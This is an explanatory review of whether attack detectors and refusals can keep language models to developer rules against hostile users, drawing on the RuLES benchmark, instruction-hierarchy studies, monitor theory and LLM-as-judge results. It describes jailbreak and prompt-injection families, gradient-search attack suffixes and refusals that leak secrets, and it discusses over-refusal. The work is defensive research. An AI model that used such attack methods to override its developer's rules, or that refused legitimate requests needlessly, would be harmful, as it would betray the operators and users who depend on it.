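# Can detecting attacks and refusing to answer make language models keep their rules against adversarial users?

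## What does following a rule against a hostile user require?

In research on large language models, rule-following means keeping to the rules a developer sets in the prompt, even when the user asks for something that conflicts with them. A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on all the text before it. Companies build these models into shop assistants, tutors, coding tools and agents that handle a person's email, and they shape each product largely through instructions written in ordinary language. A shoe shop may want its assistant to decline questions unrelated to shoes, and a bank may want its assistant never to print an access code. Some users try to make the model break these instructions, and with many models they succeed.

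One proposed remedy is to add a detector, which can be any program, model or probe that labels an input, an output or a whole exchange as suspect. When the detector raises an alarm, the system abstains, meaning that either the model refuses to answer or the software around it blocks the answer. This is appealing because the system can handle a trick question without working out the right reply, as long as it detects either the trick or a broken rule in a draft reply.

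### How a rule reaches the model

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of messages, each with a role. The developer's instructions usually go into a system message (the "system prompt") at the top, the person's requests into user messages, and the results of web searches or database queries into tool messages. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a rough consensus that the system prompt applies throughout the conversation and overrides anything later that conflicts with it. A language model learns this priority only from training examples and rewards. People often compare it to privilege in computing, but an operating system enforces privileges in code, and no code stops a model from following a user message that conflicts with the system prompt. The software joins all the messages into one sequence of tokens, usually with markers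 at the boundaries, and the rule and the attack on it both influence the next word. Some developers do not mark the system message. The published template for DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, just puts the system text in front of the conversation.

Researchers call the intended ranking of sources the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI formalised in 2024. System instructions outrank the user, and the user outranks text that arrives through tools. If a model had learned this ranking perfectly, a well-written system prompt would defeat most attacks in advance. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes this ideal and explains that a model can fall short of it by giving the lower-priority request so much weight internally that it dominates the rule.

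The placement of an instruction also affects whether a model follows it. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) reports on nearly 1.9 million replies to conflicting instructions from 14 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). When a single message contained two conflicting lines, every model followed the first line in most of the decided replies. When the lines were in separate messages, the Qwen models often followed the later one. Only the gpt-oss models, OpenAI's open-weight family, followed a policy at the start of the system message in most of its decided conflicts with later lines. In tasks that involved tools or writing files, the same policy was followed more often as a labelled user message than as a system message. On these models, then, users can still override a rule that a developer has moved into the system prompt.

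Attackers can exploit this competition from two positions. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to turn it away from its user's task. The victim is usually the user. Usage of these terms varies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, uses "jailbreak" only for prompts that elicit harmful help. It classifies a user's attempt to override the developer as "direct" prompt injection and instructions hidden in other material as "indirect" prompt injection. If a customer coaxes an access code out of a bank's assistant, that is a jailbreak in the broad sense but a direct prompt injection in OpenAI's terms.

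### RuLES, a benchmark of simple rules

A clean test of rule-following requires rules so simple that nobody can dispute whether the model kept them. *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, November 2023, revised March 2024) introduces such a test, RuLES (Rule-following Language Evaluation Scenarios). Its scenarios draw on the security properties of computer systems and on children's games. The model must not repeat a secret key in Encryption or reveal a secret number in BinarySearch. AccessControl involves several users, whose names precede their messages, and Authentication combines several rules in one task.

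The rules are either negative or affirmative. A negative rule forbids an output, such as "never print the secret key". An affirmative rule requires an output in a given situation, such as a fixed phrase in reply to a certain message. The first version had 15 scenarios and 22 rules, 9 negative and 13 affirmative. The revision has 14 scenarios and 19 rules, 9 negative and 10 affirmative, and renames the two kinds "harmless" and "helpful". The authors compare them to safety and liveness properties of computer systems. A safety property states that something bad never happens, and a liveness property states that something good eventually happens. The required behavior always depends only on the latest user message, so no test requires a long memory.

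A program of a few lines checks each reply by comparing strings, with no human or model as judge. This takes little compute and gives repeatable verdicts, but the check is somewhat literal. For negative rules, the program looks for an exact match, so if the password is "Open Sesame", a reply that contains "open sesame" passes.

The revised benchmark has 1,695 test cases in three suites. In the Benign suite, the user says nothing relevant to the rules or only triggers an affirmative one. In the Basic suite, the user asks the model outright to break a rule. For the Redteam suite, the authors themselves tried to trick models over several rounds and sorted the successful attempts into families. Besides the direct request, these are *indirection* (the user sets a seemingly innocent task), *legalese* (a misleading reading of the rule), *obfuscation* (a disguised request), *rule change* (a claim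 that a new rule has come into force) and *simulation* (a story or hypothetical in which the violation takes place).

The early results were poor. In the first version, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, failed 255 of 870 handwritten cases. The strongest GPT-4 in the revised version scored highest, at 9.54 out of 10, but still failed 93 cases. Eighteen of those were plain requests from the Basic suite, and on the Redteam suite it broke 17 of the 19 rules at least once. Judging by the published scores, about 34 of the 93 failures concerned negative rules and 59 concerned affirmative ones. The imbalance was much larger in some open models. On the Basic suite, Llama-2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, kept negative rules in 82% of cases and affirmative rules in about 2%.

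Two other findings from that period explain why people looked beyond ordinary training. Meta and Google had both trained their chat models to avoid harmful output, but those models followed rules worse than the base models they were built on. Llama-2 7B scored 6.11 before that training and 4.33 after it. Scores on negative rules also showed no positive correlation with standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so there was little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models became more capable. Fine-tuning on examples of refusal did help considerably, however. The handwritten tricks were also mild compared with an automatic search that Mu and colleagues ran, which uses a model's own gradients to find a string of characters to append to the plain request. Adding the string reduced the rate at which Vicuna 7B kept negative rules from 69.6% to 17.0%.

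### The 2023 conjecture

The discussion in the first version of the paper includes a conjecture about why this problem might still be solvable, which draws on a comparison with image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. An attacker can make a classifier label a panda a gibbon by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers have worked on that weakness for over a decade without finding a general solution. Part of the difficulty is that the classifier always outputs a label, any wrong label is enough for many attackers, and a wrong label looks exactly like a right one.

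To break a rule by revealing a key, by contrast, a model has to write one particular forbidden string out of all those it might write, which Mu and colleagues describe as a targeted generative act. They suggest that a goal of this kind may show in the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes between reading the prompt and choosing the next word. A defender who could read the goal there could detect the violation and abstain, even without a way to make the model behave correctly. Mu and colleagues offered this only as a possibility, and the 2024 revision does not repeat it.

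The argument needs three things to be true, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The claim that a violation leaves a sign is plausible almost by definition for negative rules, at least in the output, since a leaked key must appear there in some form. Recent work gives some support to the stronger claim that the violation also leaves a sign inside the model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined conflicts between system and user instructions in eight models. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, yet a simple linear readout of its internal state still predicted which instruction it would follow. When the researchers pushed that state in a suitable direction, the share of trials in which the model obeyed the system rose from 0.132 to 0.530, so the readout had found something that helps cause the behaviour. However, the conflicts concerned formatting, word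 choice and style, and the causal test covered only four of them in one model. It is not yet known whether secrets and dangerous requests leave the same trace. The claim fits affirmative rules less well. A model that must give the user a fixed phrase breaks its rule by writing anything else, so a detector has no specific content to look for.

*A detector can recognise the sign under attack.* A static test uses a fixed set of known attacks, so it shows only that a detector recognises those. In an adaptive attack, the attacker develops the attack against the particular defence, trying both to extract the key and to avoid triggering the detector. The gradient search in the RuLES paper was designed only to extract the key. If a detector is itself a neural network, it may have the same kind of blind spots as an image classifier, in which case the targeted nature of the violation would help less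 than the conjecture predicts.

A model can follow a rule against printing a key by refusing to answer. But many rules require an output, and refusing may violate those.

### Where a detector can sit

A detector can work at four points, and each gives it different material.

A detector at the input reads the user's prompt before the model answers. This takes little compute and can stop an attack early, but the detector has to predict what the model would do from the wording alone. It may flag a crude attack that would have failed anyway and miss an ordinary-looking one that would have worked. Attacks that use indirection or simulation are hard to detect because innocent people also ask for poems and stories.

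A probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) can look for the sign that the conjecture predicts. It adds little computation to what the model already does, but it requires access to the activations, which a company that uses a model through an API usually doesn't have.

A detector at the output checks the reply, where any violation of a negative rule would appear. The checking program in RuLES is a detector of this kind and could serve as a guard by blocking any reply that contains the key. As already mentioned, though, it checks only for a literal match. It misses a key in lower case and would also miss one in translation or in code, although the attacker can easily restore the original. Catching every form in which a reply can carry a secret requires a detector that can interpret the reply's meaning, and such a detector can also be deceived.

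The widest view covers the whole conversation. Some attackers spread their request over several messages, none of which looks bad alone. OpenAI describes such high-risk conversations, in which a user's intent becomes clear only in context, and tests its models on them with a safeguard that gathers signals across conversations. This approach can detect an attack late, since the evidence may be complete only after the model has given some of the help.

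Wherever it is placed, a detector also turns away some ordinary users by mistake. A detector that flags everything would catch every attack, so any claim about detection needs to include both the share of attacks stopped and the false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent cases flagged.

### How well models keep rules without added detectors

How much a detector needs to catch depends on how often the model breaks its rules without one. In early 2025, models still broke them often, even with no adversary present. In a 2025 study of system prompts, Mu and colleagues ran a stress test that added between 1 and 20 simple if-then rules to a real text-adventure assistant. Nobody attacked the model and no instructions conflicted, yet the pass rates of GPT-4o, o3-mini and three other models fell towards zero as the number of rules grew. Real system prompts in the study's collection contained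 about five such rules on average.

They also ran the RuLES cases again, this time with the rules in the system prompt. The table gives the percentage of cases passed.

| Model | Negative, Basic | Negative, Redteam | Affirmative, Basic | Affirmative, Redteam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.1 | 92.1 | 92.4 | 83.3 |
| o3-mini | 100.0 | 96.3 | 89.2 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 92.0 | 62.8 | 39.2 | 32.6 |
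| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.8 | 70.1 | 50.4 | 29.2 |
| The same Llama after further training | 98.2 | 82.3 | 84.0 | 68.5 |

The further training in the last row used realistic system prompts with good and bad replies side by side, and it lifted a small open model above GPT-4o mini. This showed that developers could improve rule-following by training for it directly. OpenAI then did so on a larger scale. According to *IH-Challenge* (2026), training on a set of instruction conflicts raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. One of these benchmarks is TensorTrust, built from an online game in which people attack and defend access codes. OpenAI reports that the model's score there rose from 0.86 to 0.94 when the defence was in the system prompt, and that the model did not start refusing everything.

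The gains are uneven across the industry. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. When a user's request conflicted with a system rule, models kept the rule 84.6% of the time on average, compared with 69.6% when the conflicting instruction arrived in a tool's output. Combined scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Models kept restrictions on disclosing information, the category closest to the Encryption scenario, against 82.0% of user requests on average, with GPT 5.4 at 95.5% and Grok 4.20 at 68.5%. They followed a blanket ban on using tools in only 53.2% of cases. Models broke rules slightly more often when requests were indirect than when they were blunt, as the RuLES families would suggest.

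In that study, adding clauses that told the model to ignore override attempts raised average compliance with a plainly stated rule from 78.3% to 93.2%. A developer can get that improvement by writing a few sentences. But the tests are static and built from templates, with only one user turn each, so the simulated users never adjust to the model's replies.

The newest models do better. In OpenAI's tests of users who try to override higher-priority instructions, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, kept to those instructions 99.99% of the time. It resisted instructions hidden in third-party content 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. An automated attacker generated these attempts, so they are a harder test than a list of known attacks. But the same automated attack programme was also used to train the model, so an attacker with a new approach may succeed more often than these averages suggest.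 Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model to that date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. It also reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, improved the handling of harmful requests, so rules in the prompt still help somewhat beyond training.

The case for a detector now rests on the rare failures of the best models, which a determined attacker can search for, and on weaker models, which still fail often. OpenAI measures the rare failures with attackers that probe the model over several turns and adapt to its answers. For a given number of attempts, it counts the model as successful only if the model resists every attack. It runs its jailbreak tests on the model alone, and in production it adds classifiers.

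## Which rules can a model keep by refusing to answer?

Even if a bank had a perfect detector, one that flagged every attack and nothing else, its system would still have to respond to the attacks it flagged. The usual response is to abstain, which keeps a negative rule but may break an affirmative one.

### The Authentication scenario

RuLES combines both kinds of rule in its Authentication scenario. The model has a secret and a password. It must give the secret to any user who enters the right password, withhold it from everyone else, and never reveal the password. A model that refuses every message keeps the two withholding rules under any attack, but it also fails every user who enters the right password, which the benchmark counts as a broken rule, just like a leak.

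Refusal is therefore a good defence only against an attacker who wants the secret. Other attackers just want to stop the service from working, and they can do this by triggering refusals. If an assistant summarises email, for example, a stranger could send a message that merely resembles an attack. The detector would flag it, and the owner of the mailbox would not get the summary they asked for.

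Early models were much easier to distract from a required output than to talk into a forbidden one. In the first version of RuLES, Mu and colleagues found that GPT-4 broke negative rules, which forbid an output, in 84 of 355 cases and affirmative rules, which require one, in 228 of 507. Of the attack strategies they tested, the gap was widest for legalese, which uses misleading readings of the rules. It made GPT-4 produce a forbidden output in 4 of 40 cases and miss a required one in 24 of 26. Not all of the failures on affirmative rules were refusals, since any reply other than the required one counts as a failure.

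### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

Mu and colleagues compare their two kinds of rule to safety (something never happens) and liveness (something must happen), terms that go back to Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). One of Lamport's examples of safety is that a program given correct input never stops without having produced the correct output. A program that runs forever and produces nothing satisfies this property. To rule out such a program, one must also prove that the program stops, which is a liveness property.

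The later formal definition of safety says that every violation happens at a definite point, after which nothing can repair it. If $\sigma$ is a sequence of steps, $\sigma_{\le i}$ its first $i$ steps and $\tau$ any continuation, then $P$ is a safety property when

$$\neg P(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \tau:\; \neg P(\sigma_{\le i}\,\tau).$$

For a rule against printing a key, the definite point is the token that completes the key. No apology afterwards takes it back.

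*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it watches a program step by step and can do nothing except halt it. The monitor can't see future steps, so it can't allow steps that break a rule and rely on later ones to fix the problem. The program may also end at any moment, so whatever the monitor has allowed so far must satisfy the rule even if the program ends there.

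A halting monitor therefore never breaks such a rule by halting too often. Schneider illustrates the drawback with a monitor that forbids everything. Several monitors running together enforce all of their separate rules. A developer can likewise add detectors to a model without weakening any negative rule, although each new detector may block some innocent replies that the others would have let through.

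One of Schneider's examples closely resembles Authentication. Once a customer has paid, an online seller may do nothing except provide the service. A halting monitor can enforce this rule, but a seller who takes the money and then stops also obeys it. No such monitor can enforce the stronger rule that payment guarantees service. In Authentication, the password corresponds to the payment, and a model that refuses corresponds to the seller who stops.

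The affirmative rules in RuLES require the model to produce a certain output in its next reply. Because of this deadline, a violation happens at a definite point, so the rules aren't strictly liveness properties. A model still can't keep them by refusing. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. This is formally a safety property, but halting the program can't enforce it because the clock keeps running. Similarly, a user who has entered the right password still lacks the secret after the model stops.

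Even for negative rules, the result assumes that the monitor detects the forbidden step before it takes effect. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if the monitor's definition covers every way of sending one, including those deep inside the system. Similarly, a rule against revealing a key works only if the monitor can detect every way of writing the key down.

### Refusals that leak

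A refusal's wording can also break a negative rule. Mu and colleagues saw many cases in which a model revealed the secret key while firmly restating that it would protect it, such as "I'm sorry, I cannot repeat the secret key 'opensesame'." A developer can prevent this by having the software send a fixed refusal instead of one the model writes.

A refusal can leak information even if its wording never changes. If a system withholds a reply only when the reply contains the key, the refusal tells the user something about the key. "Never print the key" and "never let the user learn the key" are therefore different rules. The second is what Schneider calls an information-flow policy, a restriction on what someone can infer from a system's behaviour. No halting monitor can enforce such a policy exactly, because whether information leaks in one conversation depends on what the system would have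 replied in others, and the monitor has access only to the current conversation. In practice, monitors enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak but also blocks some harmless behaviour. A chat assistant, for example, might refuse every question about the key in the same words, including innocent ones such as how to reset it.

### Replacing a bad reply

Besides refusing, a system can send a different reply. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors that can halt a program, suppress single actions and insert actions of their own. The closest equivalent for a language model is a guard that reads each draft and replaces it with a safe fallback reply if necessary.

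Ligatti and colleagues require a good monitor to be sound and transparent. A monitor is *sound* if all its output obeys the rule, and *transparent* if it preserves the meaning of any behaviour that already obeyed the rule. A monitor that only has to be sound can enforce any rule by giving the same output every time, as a model does when it refuses everything.

With both requirements in place, Ligatti and colleagues prove that for any property of a single run, some edit automaton can enforce it. The automaton holds back the program's actions until it can confirm that they obey the rule, then releases them all at once. In their example, a shopper must pay for any apples taken. If the shopper takes apples before paying, the automaton holds back that action. If the shopper then pays, the automaton releases both actions. Otherwise, it issues a warning and cancels the purchase.

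The theorem assumes that doing nothing obeys every rule. In Authentication, doing nothing breaks a rule once the user enters the right password, so the monitor would have to supply the secret itself. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor may be unable to produce data such as keys and passwords. A guard that stored the password and the secret could compare strings and handle the scenario alone, but then the bank would not need the language model. If the rule required an accurate summary of every contract, the guard would need to be able to write the summary.

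Holding back actions also works only if the delay does no harm. Some programs need the result of each action before they can choose the next, so the monitor has to pass actions on one by one. Ligatti and colleagues prove that if such a program may attempt any sequence of actions, the monitor can enforce only safety properties, even if it can insert and suppress actions. An AI agent that queries a database and plans its next step from the result is in much the same situation.

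The simplest fallback is to have the same model redraft its reply until one passes a check. Mu and colleagues considered this for RuLES but dismissed it as unrealistic, because real applications don't have a program that can determine with certainty whether a reply broke a rule.

Developers have nevertheless moved away from flat refusals. OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to give what it calls safe completions. The model answers as helpfully as its safety policy allows, perhaps in general terms without the dangerous detail, and if it declines, it offers a safe alternative. This approach suits questions that either a student or a criminal might ask. It helps little with a rule like the one in Authentication, where the user is entitled to either the whole secret or none of it.

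### Training a model to refuse

The model itself can also be trained to refuse. In the revised version of RuLES, Mu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on 475 easy cases with refusals as the replies, and its score rose from 4.33 to 8.28 out of 10.

The model could not have scored 8.28 overall by refusing everything. The overall score is the average of six sub-scores, one for each kind of rule in each of the three suites. A model that refused every message would get 10 on the three for negative rules and 0 on the three for affirmative rules, for an average of 5.0, which is still higher than the original model's score. Even with perfect marks on negative rules, a model needs an average of at least 6.56 on affirmative rules to reach 8.28, and the affirmative scores did rise.

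Refusals can help a model keep affirmative rules, which require it to produce a certain output, probably because of the form the attacks take. A typical attack on such a rule takes two messages. In the first, the user asks the model to ignore the rule, and in the second, the user says whatever is supposed to trigger the required output. If the model refuses the first message but still gives the required output in response to the second, it has kept the rule.

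Such training would probably produce a smaller gain against new attacks, because the training cases resembled the test cases, as Mu and colleagues themselves warn.

### Coverage and selective risk

Over-refusal is the refusal of innocent requests. Developers usually measure it by giving the model harmless prompts, often ones worded like forbidden requests, and counting how many it declines. To compare that cost with the benefit of refusing, it helps to borrow two quantities from selective classification, the study of classifiers that may abstain. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that the system answers. *Selective risk* is the share of its answers that are wrong. If $S$ is the set of inputs that the system chooses to answer,

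$$\text{coverage} = \Pr[x \in S], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\Pr[x \in S \text{ and the answer is wrong}]}{\Pr[x \in S]}.$$

Suppose a hypothetical assistant receives 1,000 messages and, without a detector, breaks a rule in 50 of its replies. A moderate detector withholds 100 replies, 40 that break a rule and 60 that don't. A strict detector withholds 500 replies and lets one violation through.

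| System | Replies sent | Violations among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 1,000 | 50 | 100% | 5% |
| Moderate detector | 900 | 10 | 90% | 1.1% |
| Strict detector | 500 | 1 | 50% | 0.2% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined |

The strict detector has the lowest selective risk, but choosing between the detectors also requires deciding how bad a withheld reply is compared with a violation. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) reviews some research that assigns a fixed penalty $\alpha$ to each abstention. If a violation has a penalty of 1, the average penalty per message is 0.05 without a detector, $0.01 + 0.1\alpha$ with the moderate one and $0.001 + 0.5\alpha$ with the strict one. The moderate detector is better than no detector if $\alpha$ is below 0.4. The strict one is better than the moderate one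 only if withholding a reply is almost harmless, with $\alpha$ below about 0.02.

$\alpha$ may well be that small for a shop assistant that declines an odd question. But when an affirmative rule requires a reply, a refusal is also a violation, so $\alpha$ is 1. If all 1,000 messages fell under such rules, the moderate detector would raise the average loss from 0.05 to 0.11.

These figures also apply only to a fixed mix of messages, and an attacker can change the mix. Ten violations in 900 replies is a low rate among ordinary users, but an attacker who finds a message that causes a violation can send it repeatedly, making the selective risk 100% for those messages.

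### A guarantee against arbitrary inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proved that abstaining can still provide a guarantee under these conditions for classifiers that answer yes or no. For rule-following, the yes-or-no question might be whether an exchange breaks a rule.

The learner starts with $n$ labelled examples from an ordinary source and trains a classifier $h$ that fits them all. An adversary who knows $h$, the examples and the algorithm takes $n$ fresh inputs from the same source and changes any number of them in any way. The learner then receives the whole batch without labels and decides which inputs to classify and which to reject.

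The algorithm, Rejectron, searches for another classifier that agrees with $h$ on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch. The training examples don't determine which classifier is right on those inputs, so Rejectron rejects them. It repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no such classifier disagrees with $h$ on more than a set share $\epsilon$ of the batch.

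With $\epsilon$ set to the value below, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the adversary does, $h$ misclassifies at most a share $\epsilon$ of the batch and Rejectron rejects at most a share $\epsilon$ of the original, unaltered inputs:

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, which measures the family's flexibility as the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible combination. With $d = 10$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is about 17% for 10,000 examples and 6% for 100,000.

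The error bound holds because the correct classifier belongs to the family and agrees with $h$ on the training examples, so it is one of the possible rivals. If $h$ were still wrong on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the batch, the correct classifier would disagree with it there, and Rejectron could not have stopped. Rejectron rarely rejects unaltered inputs because it never rejects a training example, and the unaltered inputs come from the same source.

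The second half of the guarantee also protects against an attacker who wants to cause refusals. No matter how the attacker alters its own inputs, the system rejects at most a small share of everyone else's. The theorem doesn't limit how many of the altered inputs are rejected, and Rejectron may reject all of them.

A chat assistant would struggle to meet the conditions of this guarantee. The correct classifier must belong to a known family of limited VC dimension, and what counts as a violation must not change between training and use. If even the best classifier in the family errs at a rate $\eta$, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$. Large neural networks are also very flexible, and a family with a VC dimension of one billion would need about nine trillion labelled examples, plus a test batch of the same size, for a bound of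 10%.

The learner must also see the batch of test inputs before it decides what to reject. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that no learner can give such a guarantee without unlabelled test inputs. Chat messages, however, arrive one at a time and need an immediate answer. In the hardest version of that setting, where inputs can come in any order, even a classifier as simple as an interval on a line is impossible to learn. For systems that must answer immediately, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the algorithm afterwards, for instance once a day on the images that a content filter has already let through. A bank could review its assistant's conversations in the same way. It would find a leaked access code only after the attacker had it, but it could then change the code and block the trick in future.

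## Is it easier to notice a broken rule than to avoid breaking it?

A detector is worth adding only if it catches violations that the model failed to avoid. This is easy when a string comparison can check the rule. For most written rules, though, the only program that can tell whether a reply breaks them is another language model, or the same one with a different prompt. Whether detection helps then depends on whether language models are better at judging replies than at writing them.

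Many everyday tasks are easier to check than to do. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which takes many attempts to solve but almost no effort to check. A judge that checks whether a model followed its rules has some similar advantages. The judge reads the finished reply, whereas the model may begin a sentence that can only end in a violation. Training also pushes the model to satisfy the user, who may be the attacker, while the judge's prompt can present the whole exchange as material to examine, with no request to satisfy. And the judge only has to answer yes or no, while the model has to find an acceptable reply among many possible ones.

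However, the judge may make the same mistakes as the model, especially if the two are the same model. For example, both may accept the same misleading reading of a rule. The judge also has to read text that the attacker wrote or influenced. A developer could show it only the reply, but the reply alone often doesn't show whether the model broke a rule. In the Authentication scenario, printing the secret is correct only after the user gives the right password, so the judge needs to see the user's message, including any tricks in it.

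The size of the advantage also depends on the rule. To check a reply against "never print the key", the judge looks for the key. If a rule requires a certain phrase whenever the user meets some condition, the judge must first work out whether the user met it, which may be the step the model got wrong.

### GPT-4 as a judge of RuLES exchanges

Mu and colleagues tested models as judges in the first version of RuLES. The judge saw a scenario's rules, a user message and a reply, and had to answer "fail" if the reply broke any rule and "pass" otherwise. GPT-4 was right on 82.1% of the 1,098 exchanges. It flagged 94.0% of the violations (recall), and 76.0% of the replies it flagged had broken a rule (precision).

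These three figures determine the false-positive rate. Let $\pi$ be the share of exchanges that contained a violation. GPT-4 missed 6% of the violations, which is $0.06\pi$ of all exchanges. It flagged $0.94\pi$ correctly, and since 24% of its flags were wrong, its false alarms came to $0.94\pi \times 0.24/0.76 \approx 0.297\pi$. The two kinds of error together make up the 17.9% of cases that it got wrong:

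$$0.06\pi + 0.297\pi = 0.179 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi \approx 0.50.$$

About half of the sampled replies were therefore violations, and GPT-4 wrongly flagged $0.297 \times 0.50 / 0.50 \approx 30\%$ of the compliant replies. It caught roughly 518 of 551 violations and wrongly flagged roughly 164 of 547 compliant replies.

The paper's main text counts violations as positives, as this calculation does, but an appendix treats "pass" as the positive prediction. Under the appendix's convention, GPT-4 would still have made one kind of error often, missing 30% of the violations, but it would have wrongly flagged only 6% of the compliant replies.

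When GPT-4 wrote the replies, it failed 255 of 870 handwritten cases, or 29%. By a rough calculation, if a second copy had judged those replies with the error rates derived above, it would have stopped about 240 of the 255 violations but also withheld about 184 of the 615 good replies. The system would have answered 51% of the messages, and 3.4% of its answers would have broken a rule. Under the appendix's convention, it would have answered 75% of the messages, with violations in about 12% of its answers.

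The judge is useful because it flags many violations that the same model commits. But it also withholds three in ten good replies, which is a lot for a shop assistant. In ordinary traffic, where violations are rarer, most of the alarms could be false.

### Choosing the best of 32 replies

A judge can also select a reply instead of blocking one. In *best-of-N sampling*, a model writes $N$ replies to the same message, and the system returns the one the judge rates highest. In the revised version of RuLES, Mu and colleagues tried this with the Llama-2 7B base model, using the benchmark's own scoring program as a perfect judge. With $N = 32$, the score rose by about 3.3 points on a 10-point scale. This brought the small model almost level with the strongest GPT-4, but it took 32 times as much computation as writing a single reply.

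The gain shows that the small model could write a compliant reply to most of the messages, just not reliably. If each attempt complies with probability $p$, independently of the others, then at least one of $N$ attempts complies with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $N = 32$, this is 97%. A perfect judge can therefore turn a model that breaks a rule nine times out of ten into one that almost always keeps it.

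A real judge gains less because it sometimes approves a violation. Suppose it approves 70% of compliant replies and 6% of violations, like GPT-4 on the reading used above, and the system returns any reply that it approves. With $p = 0.1$, the share of approved replies that comply is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.70}{0.1 \times 0.70 + 0.9 \times 0.06} \approx 56\%.$$

Drawing more samples doesn't raise this figure, since every further batch contains the same mixture, whereas with a perfect judge it approaches 100% as $N$ grows. The result could be worse in practice, because a judge's mistakes are unlikely to be random. If the judge always misclassifies a certain kind of violation as compliant, 32 attempts give the model 32 chances to produce one. Mu and colleagues expected an imperfect classifier to achieve somewhat less than their 3.3 points.

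### Generation and judgment in the same model

Other researchers have compared the two abilities directly, mostly on tasks without an attacker. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) argue that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. This is their response to the doubt that a model that understands the flaws in its answer might have been able to avoid them.

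To test this, they trained models at OpenAI to write answers, judge whether an answer was flawed and write critiques. Each model learned all three skills together, so it judged answers with the same knowledge it used to write them. The tasks were summarising a passage on a given topic and four artificial problems, such as adding six-digit numbers and putting words in alphabetical order. The researchers measured the average quality of a model's answers, then measured it again when the model chose the better of two of its own answers. The improvement is the *generator-discriminator gap*. It was positive except where a model could not do the task at all.

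That supports the argument that checking is easier, but only weakly, because any judge that picks the better answer more often than chance produces a positive gap. A defense against attackers has to do much better than chance.

Saunders and colleagues also compared the models' yes-or-no judgments with their written critiques. The judgments were better for summarisation, which suggests that the models detected some flaws they could not describe, but the critiques were better for addition problems and reading comprehension. A guard that must name the broken rule before it blocks a reply may therefore miss some violations, depending on the task.

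One part of the study did involve deception, with some people hiding a flaw in a summary and others searching for it. Unaided searchers found the intended flaw 27% of the time, and those who could read a model's critiques found it 45% of the time. Even with the critiques, searchers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

Judging also becomes harder when the wrong answers are subtler. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language tasks, both at writing an answer and at selecting the correct one from a list. On 10 of the tasks, at least one of the models matched or beat people at writing but did worse than people at selecting. In a news summarisation task, GPT-4 selected the right summary every time when the alternatives were off-topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were consistently accurate.

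This finding compares models with people, although it is sometimes taken to mean that models generate better than they judge. A person who wrote as well as GPT-4 would be expected to judge better than GPT-4 did. In the same study's image tests, the models that selected pictures were right more often than the model that made them. Still, the drop to 19% is a concern for detectors, because a hostile user has an incentive to look for violations that resemble compliant replies.

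*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) measured how often a model's judgment agrees with its own answer. For GPT-4 in June 2023, the average across five tasks was 76%. The task closest to rule-following gave the model a persona, such as an advocate for gun control, and a conflicting request, such as to write about the benefits of the right to bear arms. The model was supposed to prioritize the persona. It then judged whether its text was more likely to come from that persona or from one that fitted the request. GPT-4's judgment agreed with its answer in 52% of cases, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

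The low figure is less discouraging for detection than it looks, because Li and colleagues count some correct detections as inconsistencies. In the example they print, the model ignores its persona and writes in favour of gun rights, then correctly attributes the text to the rival persona. A guard that did this would have caught the violation. A model that always endorsed its own text would be perfectly consistent on this task but useless for detecting its own violations. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned an open model, Alpaca-30B, on cases where its answers and judgments agreed. Its consistency rose from 60% to 93%, and its judgments became 6.3% more accurate on average across the tasks, although greater consistency does not guarantee greater accuracy.

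Phute and colleagues applied the idea directly to jailbreaks in *LLM Self Defense* (2023). They put a model's reply into a new prompt and asked another instance of a model whether the text was harmful. With GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as judges, this reduced the success rate of the attacks they tried to almost zero. The judge doesn't need to see the attacker's prompt, which removes much of the attacker's influence over it. But the attacks weren't designed to get harmful text past a judge. A judge can also often recognise harm from the reply alone, unlike a breach of the Authentication rules.

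### The dispute over verification

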